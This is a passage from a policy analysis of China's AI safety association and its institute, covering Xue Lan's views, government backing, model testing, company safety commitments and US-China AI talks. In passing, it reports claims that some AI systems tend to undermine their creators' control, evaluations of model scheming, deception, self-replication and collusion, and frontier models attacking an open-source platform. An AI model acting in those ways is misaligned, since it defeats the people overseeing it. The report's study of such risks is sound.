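The institute says the forum drew over 300 people in person and more than 150,000 online views. The forum's other products were also mostly about policy, including a framework from Tsinghua's public policy school for governing the risks of AI agents. Xue also spoke alongside Bengio at Concordia AI's forum on frontier and agentic AI safety during the conference.

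### Meetings with foreign safety institutes

At the July dialogue, the association met people from several countries that have AI safety institutes. The report on the dialogue names countries and embassies but no institutes, so it's unclear whether anyone from the institutes attended.

The institute has publicised many other foreign contacts since then. According to its home page, South Korean diplomats visited in August, and experts discussed AI governance at a session in New York during the UN General Assembly in September. Neither was a meeting with a foreign safety institute, and there is no clear public record of the institute or the association holding one by early December 2026, though closed meetings may well have taken place.

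Governments have meanwhile held talks that neither body led. Officials from the two countries' foreign ministries chaired the AI dialogue between China and Britain in Beijing in May 2026, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026).

### What Xue says at home

On the extreme risks themselves, the evidence suggests that Xue is not telling foreigners the warnings they like to hear while reassuring people in China.

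Xue has signed strong warnings alongside foreign scientists. In May 2024 he co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, with Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others. The paper listed an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI among the possible outcomes. In July 2025 he signed the "Shanghai Consensus" of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its signatories said that some current systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control, and called for red lines with compliance that other countries could verify. The next statement in the series, from London in 2026, concerned AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories but does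 not mention Xue.

Xue's July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, is better evidence of his own views than a signature, which shows only that he accepts a text, usually one that other people drafted. In the newsletter Pekingnology's translation, he divided AI risks into misuse, loss of control and broad effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI systems. He also described a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become. He called the point where humans drop out of the process "a stage that must be avoided."

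This is more explicit than anything in his published answers to Sanders, who had asked about policy and diplomacy. Xue also raised the question of a pause in AI development, noting that more people in the industry were asking about it, but he did not endorse one. In his October essay, he cited the call for a pause by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a sign of growing international concern. China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering", according to Lee.

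The political messages differ much more. Xue admitted to Sanders that Chinese regulation had problems, but told *People's Daily* that "No other country is as proactive" in guiding AI. He praised Xi's vision and the Party's ability to learn, and said there was little reason to expect more from the United States for now. The setting explains some of the difference. Three days before the Capitol Hill meeting, 人民日报's *推动完善人工智能全球治理* (2026) had featured him in a series on studying Xi Jinping Thought, and scholars don't use that platform to criticize the government.

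The October essay is harsher. Xue accused technologically leading countries, clearly meaning mainly the United States, of presenting a technological blockade as governance. A shorter version for another official newspaper, *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* (2026), opens with two recent break-ins by frontier models, including a foreign model's attack on an open-source platform. Neither essay gives an example of a dangerous Chinese model.

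Even so, Xue's practical requests are almost the same in both languages. He told Chinese readers that consensus between great powers is often the foundation of global governance, and he expected the US-China talks to prioritise a system for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. He wanted countries to recognise each other's safety evaluations, because at present a model can pass one country's evaluation and nobody elsewhere can check that result against their own system. He also thought countries could agree on the dangers of AI that helps design weapons of mass destruction, AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control.

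In Geneva Xue had asked national safety institutions to work together more closely. In the longer October essay he said they don't because the major countries' institutes had split along political lines and their international network was not inclusive. He did not mention the association, which was supposed to help solve this problem. He suggested instead that WAICO take up the work, with its first working groups on weapons, infrastructure and loss of control.

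## How much authority and safety work stand behind what the institute presents?

The association has the Chinese government's approval, but no known power to negotiate on the government's behalf or to make a company submit a model for testing. Some of its members do serious safety work, above all the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but I-AIIG does not test models itself.

### Official backing

For the association's first five months, public evidence of government support came from people close to the association, chiefly Fu Ying in Paris. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng told its plenary in Shanghai that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government." Huo directs the Center for Innovation-Driven Development, part of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. Concordia AI calls his statement the first public confirmation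 of that support by an official.

The reported remark leaves unclear whether support means money, instructions or just permission, and which part of the government is responsible. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues suggested the NDRC as a possible sponsor, and Huo's appearance fits that guess. But two of the eight members belong to the industry ministry, and the science ministry reported on the institute's work for the Chinese side in Delhi. A foreign safety institute that talks to the association can't easily tell whose views it is hearing.

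The claim to represent China is therefore partly right. The association brings together most of the Chinese institutions that foreign AI safety specialists would want to meet, and an official has vouched for it. But there is no public evidence that it can commit the government to anything. If Xue Lan or Andrew Yao agreed to a red line at one of its events, a ministry would still have to adopt it.

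### Staff and budget

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at the association, and its website was only in English. AI Frontiers reported the same lack of staff and money after the Shanghai conference that July. The British institute, by contrast, had its own staff and a large budget from the start.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the association's members have their own researchers and budgets, and Canada and France also chose networks. The members' staff can write a benchmark or host a delegation, but they work for their own employers, and the association has no visible team it could order to test an important new model in the week it comes out.

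Both findings are from 2025, so the association may have hired people since. Its dialogue in Shanghai in July 2026 still relied on its members' own researchers.

### What the members test

Three members evaluate AI models: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer and colleagues describe tests ranging from checks for answers that the government thinks would harm China's image to tests, much like those a foreign safety institute might run, of whether a model would advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality and nature of these evaluations are sometimes unclear.

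China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out safety evaluations, which are mainly meant to prevent politically sensitive output. A test for *anquan* may therefore have nothing to do with weapons.

The best evidence of work on catastrophic risks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework, written with Concordia AI, and a technical report applying the framework to 18 leading Chinese and foreign models. For each type of danger the framework sets a red line and an earlier warning indicator, and the evaluators looked for evidence that a model had crossed either. They covered seven areas, according to Concordia AI:

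- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that runs without human control
- strategic deception and scheming, in which a model misleads people to pursue its own ends
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

This is close to what the British institute does, and the Shanghai laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark remarked on how similar the risks and methods were to American and British ones. Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on deception or weapons of mass destruction. AI Frontiers still judged the field far less developed in China than in the United States and Britain.

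The laboratory also researches how to make models safer. In 2025 it announced a project to mathematically verify code written by AI agents, and a model trained to reason about safety before it answers. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues for a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability. Huo singled out this idea for praise in his speech to the plenary, so at least one official knew of the laboratory's work.

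However, the framework is a guideline that developers can ignore, and a bad result in the technical report would not by itself have stopped anyone from releasing a model. The laboratory also develops its own models, which makes it a less independent judge than a government institute with no products.

Reports from 2026 suggest that testing has spread more than concern about extreme risks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of accounts for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes a distributed network of specialised safety and evaluation institutions in China. Graylin, who talked to people at the leading Chinese developers and to contacts close to the regulators, found that the developers generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, and that for regulators "safety" mostly meant security and control of information. Loss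 of control was largely missing from the developers' priorities, though it was gaining attention in some safety institutions.

Several people told Graylin that American limits on chip exports make this worse, because a developer short of computing power will test less thoroughly. They have an obvious interest in saying so. Thorough testing does take computing power, but a company with more chips might just as well use them to train a bigger model.

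### The companies' safety commitments

The association has also lent its name to a set of voluntary promises by Chinese AI companies. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group whose secretariat is at CAICT, published the first version in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. CAICT then led the revision that the association released in July 2025 as CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Under the revised version, companies promise to:

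1. set up a safety team with a named leader, define "baselines" for risk, manage risks throughout a model's life, and take suitable precautions when releasing models openly
2. test models before releasing or updating them, including by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses
3. protect training data and users' data, and watch for "poisoned" data that someone has planted to corrupt a model
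4. secure the hardware and software that their systems run on, and prepare for incidents
5. tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry
6. carry out frontier safety research and guard against misuse in high-risk situations
7. take part in international dialogue on AI safety, share good practice, and help people learn to use AI

The first five are unchanged from 2024, and the seventh is new. The sixth used to be only about research. It now includes preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing misuse more carefully, but it no longer mentions AI agents and robots and does not define the frontier risks.

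AI Frontiers says the Chinese commitments closely mirror those that developers from around the world made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The two sets cover similar ground, but the Chinese text is weaker on the most important point. In Seoul, companies pledged to set concrete risk thresholds that would trigger action to reduce the risk. The Chinese framework lets each company choose "realistic" baselines and doesn't say what must happen when a model exceeds them. The testing commitment prioritizes general abilities such as reasoning, and performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law. It doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. A company that used its own definition of "high-risk" could keep all seven promises without checking whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent.

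Sources disagree about whether DeepSeek took part in the second round. AI Frontiers says it was "conspicuously absent". Concordia AI reports that a website run by CAICT and the alliance showed five new signatories (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. The framework's published text names no companies, so it doesn't settle the matter. Both accounts could be true if the website carried over the names from 2024 but DeepSeek did not endorse the new version. The sources establish only that DeepSeek signed the first set. This uncertainty is awkward because Yao had held up DeepSeek as a Chinese success at the association's launch.

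Little is known about whether the companies keep their promises. In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of what they were doing, and the website summarised 43 common practices. Concordia AI found these too generic to reveal much about any one company. CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and "testing and verification", which would be an improvement if outsiders could see the results. But the framework names no auditor and sets no penalty, and CAICT both promotes the scheme and collects the evidence.

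Zhipu AI was initially the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined on the sidelines of the Paris summit. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the three had fulfilled them. Companies elsewhere also had a mixed record, so the failure partly reflects a general weakness of voluntary promises.

### Is a contact point worth having?

The main criticism of the association is that it exists for diplomacy. After the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety, many observers expected a body that would test Chinese models. AI Frontiers says China instead got "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", and that the association had taken little substantive action on potentially global risks.

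Singer and colleagues also defend the association, arguing that a clear "docking point" for foreign counterparts could help even if it adds no new capacity. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports a related case for talks between the two governments. Former American officials told the *South China Morning Post* that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That benefit doesn't depend on trust, and meetings between safety institutes could offer some of it with less political risk.

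The point of contact is useful only if foreign institutes use it, and no formal meeting with a foreign safety institute is publicly known. The British institute had already approached Chinese organisations without it, and Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming. So there was some demand for contact, but a government that wants a technical partner in China can go directly to the laboratory that does the work.

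The other argument in the association's favour is that it may have influence within China. Singer and colleagues expect its real effect to come through its members and leading experts, who gained political capital from its successful launch. They see a possible sign of this in an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. That call resembled what the association had proposed in Paris two months earlier.

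That evidence is suggestive at best. The expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, and the university is not a member of the association. In a speech in Shanghai that July, according to Concordia AI, Zheng warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control." He had not previously been vocal about such risks. If people outside the association's circle were already worried, the leadership may have heard the warning from them, which makes it harder to credit the association.

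The association's leading figures also had access to senior officials before it existed. Xue already advised the State Council, and Xi Jinping had publicly praised Yao's scientific work in a 2024 letter. During the July 2025 conference season, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The association may have made such meetings a little easier to arrange, but it's hard to believe they depended on it.

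Xi's speech at the 2026 conference in Shanghai dealt with safety at enough length that a leading AI safety researcher joked to other attendees that the remarks "could have been written by me", according to Graylin and colleagues. Their findings among developers and regulators at the same conference show that practice still lagged far behind the speech.

The strongest argument for the association's influence within China concerns the influence it could have in the future. If a serious AI accident happened in China, the government would want advice quickly, and the association's experts already know one another, the foreign literature and their counterparts abroad.

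### The international network and the American blacklist

China was probably still outside the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in October 2026, since Xue complained that month that the network was not inclusive. The association was supposed to make China easier to include, but it was founded just as American enthusiasm faded. The United States had chaired the network and committed $11 million to it, including $3.8 million through the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration largely dismantled in early 2025, as Singer and colleagues note.

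A month after the Paris launch, the US Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy to its Entity List, a trade blacklist that the United States generally justifies by an organisation's ties to a foreign military. The listing restricts trade and technology transfers to the academy by anyone under American jurisdiction. It doesn't forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers points out that the line between conversation and technology transfer is unclear for a subject as technical as AI, and expects a chilling effect. An American researcher could probably discuss the principles of red-teaming with the academy, but might want a lawyer's opinion before sharing a tool for it. Since the academy is one of the association's three main evaluators, the listing hinders the joint technical work that a network of safety institutes is meant to do.

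The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai in July 2026 was to remove Chinese companies from American blacklists. Graylin favours trying this conditionally with a few non-sensitive firms, partly in return for a shared vocabulary for AI incidents and jointly recognised safety tests. Such a deal would give the association's evaluators work to do with their American counterparts, but only the two governments could make it.

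### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China now has a much weightier international body of its own in WAICO. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Xi presented the organisation as a milestone and promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries.

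Unlike the association, WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation, and it plainly has the backing of China's top leaders. But no major Western democracy has joined, so China can't use it to reach the British or American safety institutes. Its early agenda also focuses mostly on training, computing power and data for poorer countries. Graylin suspects that China wants it to set standards before the UN does, but still recommends that outsiders take part in its technical work on evaluation.

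WAICO could leave the association with less to do, especially if it sets up the safety working groups that Xue suggested. It could also use the association's members as its technical experts, which would give them a larger audience.

### Who speaks for China to the United States

China and the United States held their planned AI talks in New York on 20 September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. The meeting was mainly about trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Neither article mentions the association or the institute.

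The association's absence from the head table means little by itself, because governments send politicians to such meetings. The Treasury and the trade representative led the American delegation, rather than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the absence does show who has authority over the most important relationship. China used its trade negotiators for AI talks with Washington, and in May it had used its foreign ministry for the dialogue with Britain.

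Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Besides the channel for AI incidents, the two governments agreed to hold another round of dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). It is unclear whether that round happened as a separate meeting. On 24 November, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), still described it as scheduled for that month.

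Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). In the same interview, he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

The association could help most with testing. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trade negotiators can't do that without specialists, and the obvious Chinese candidates work at CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and Yao's institute at Tsinghua. Neither government has publicly said whom China would send.
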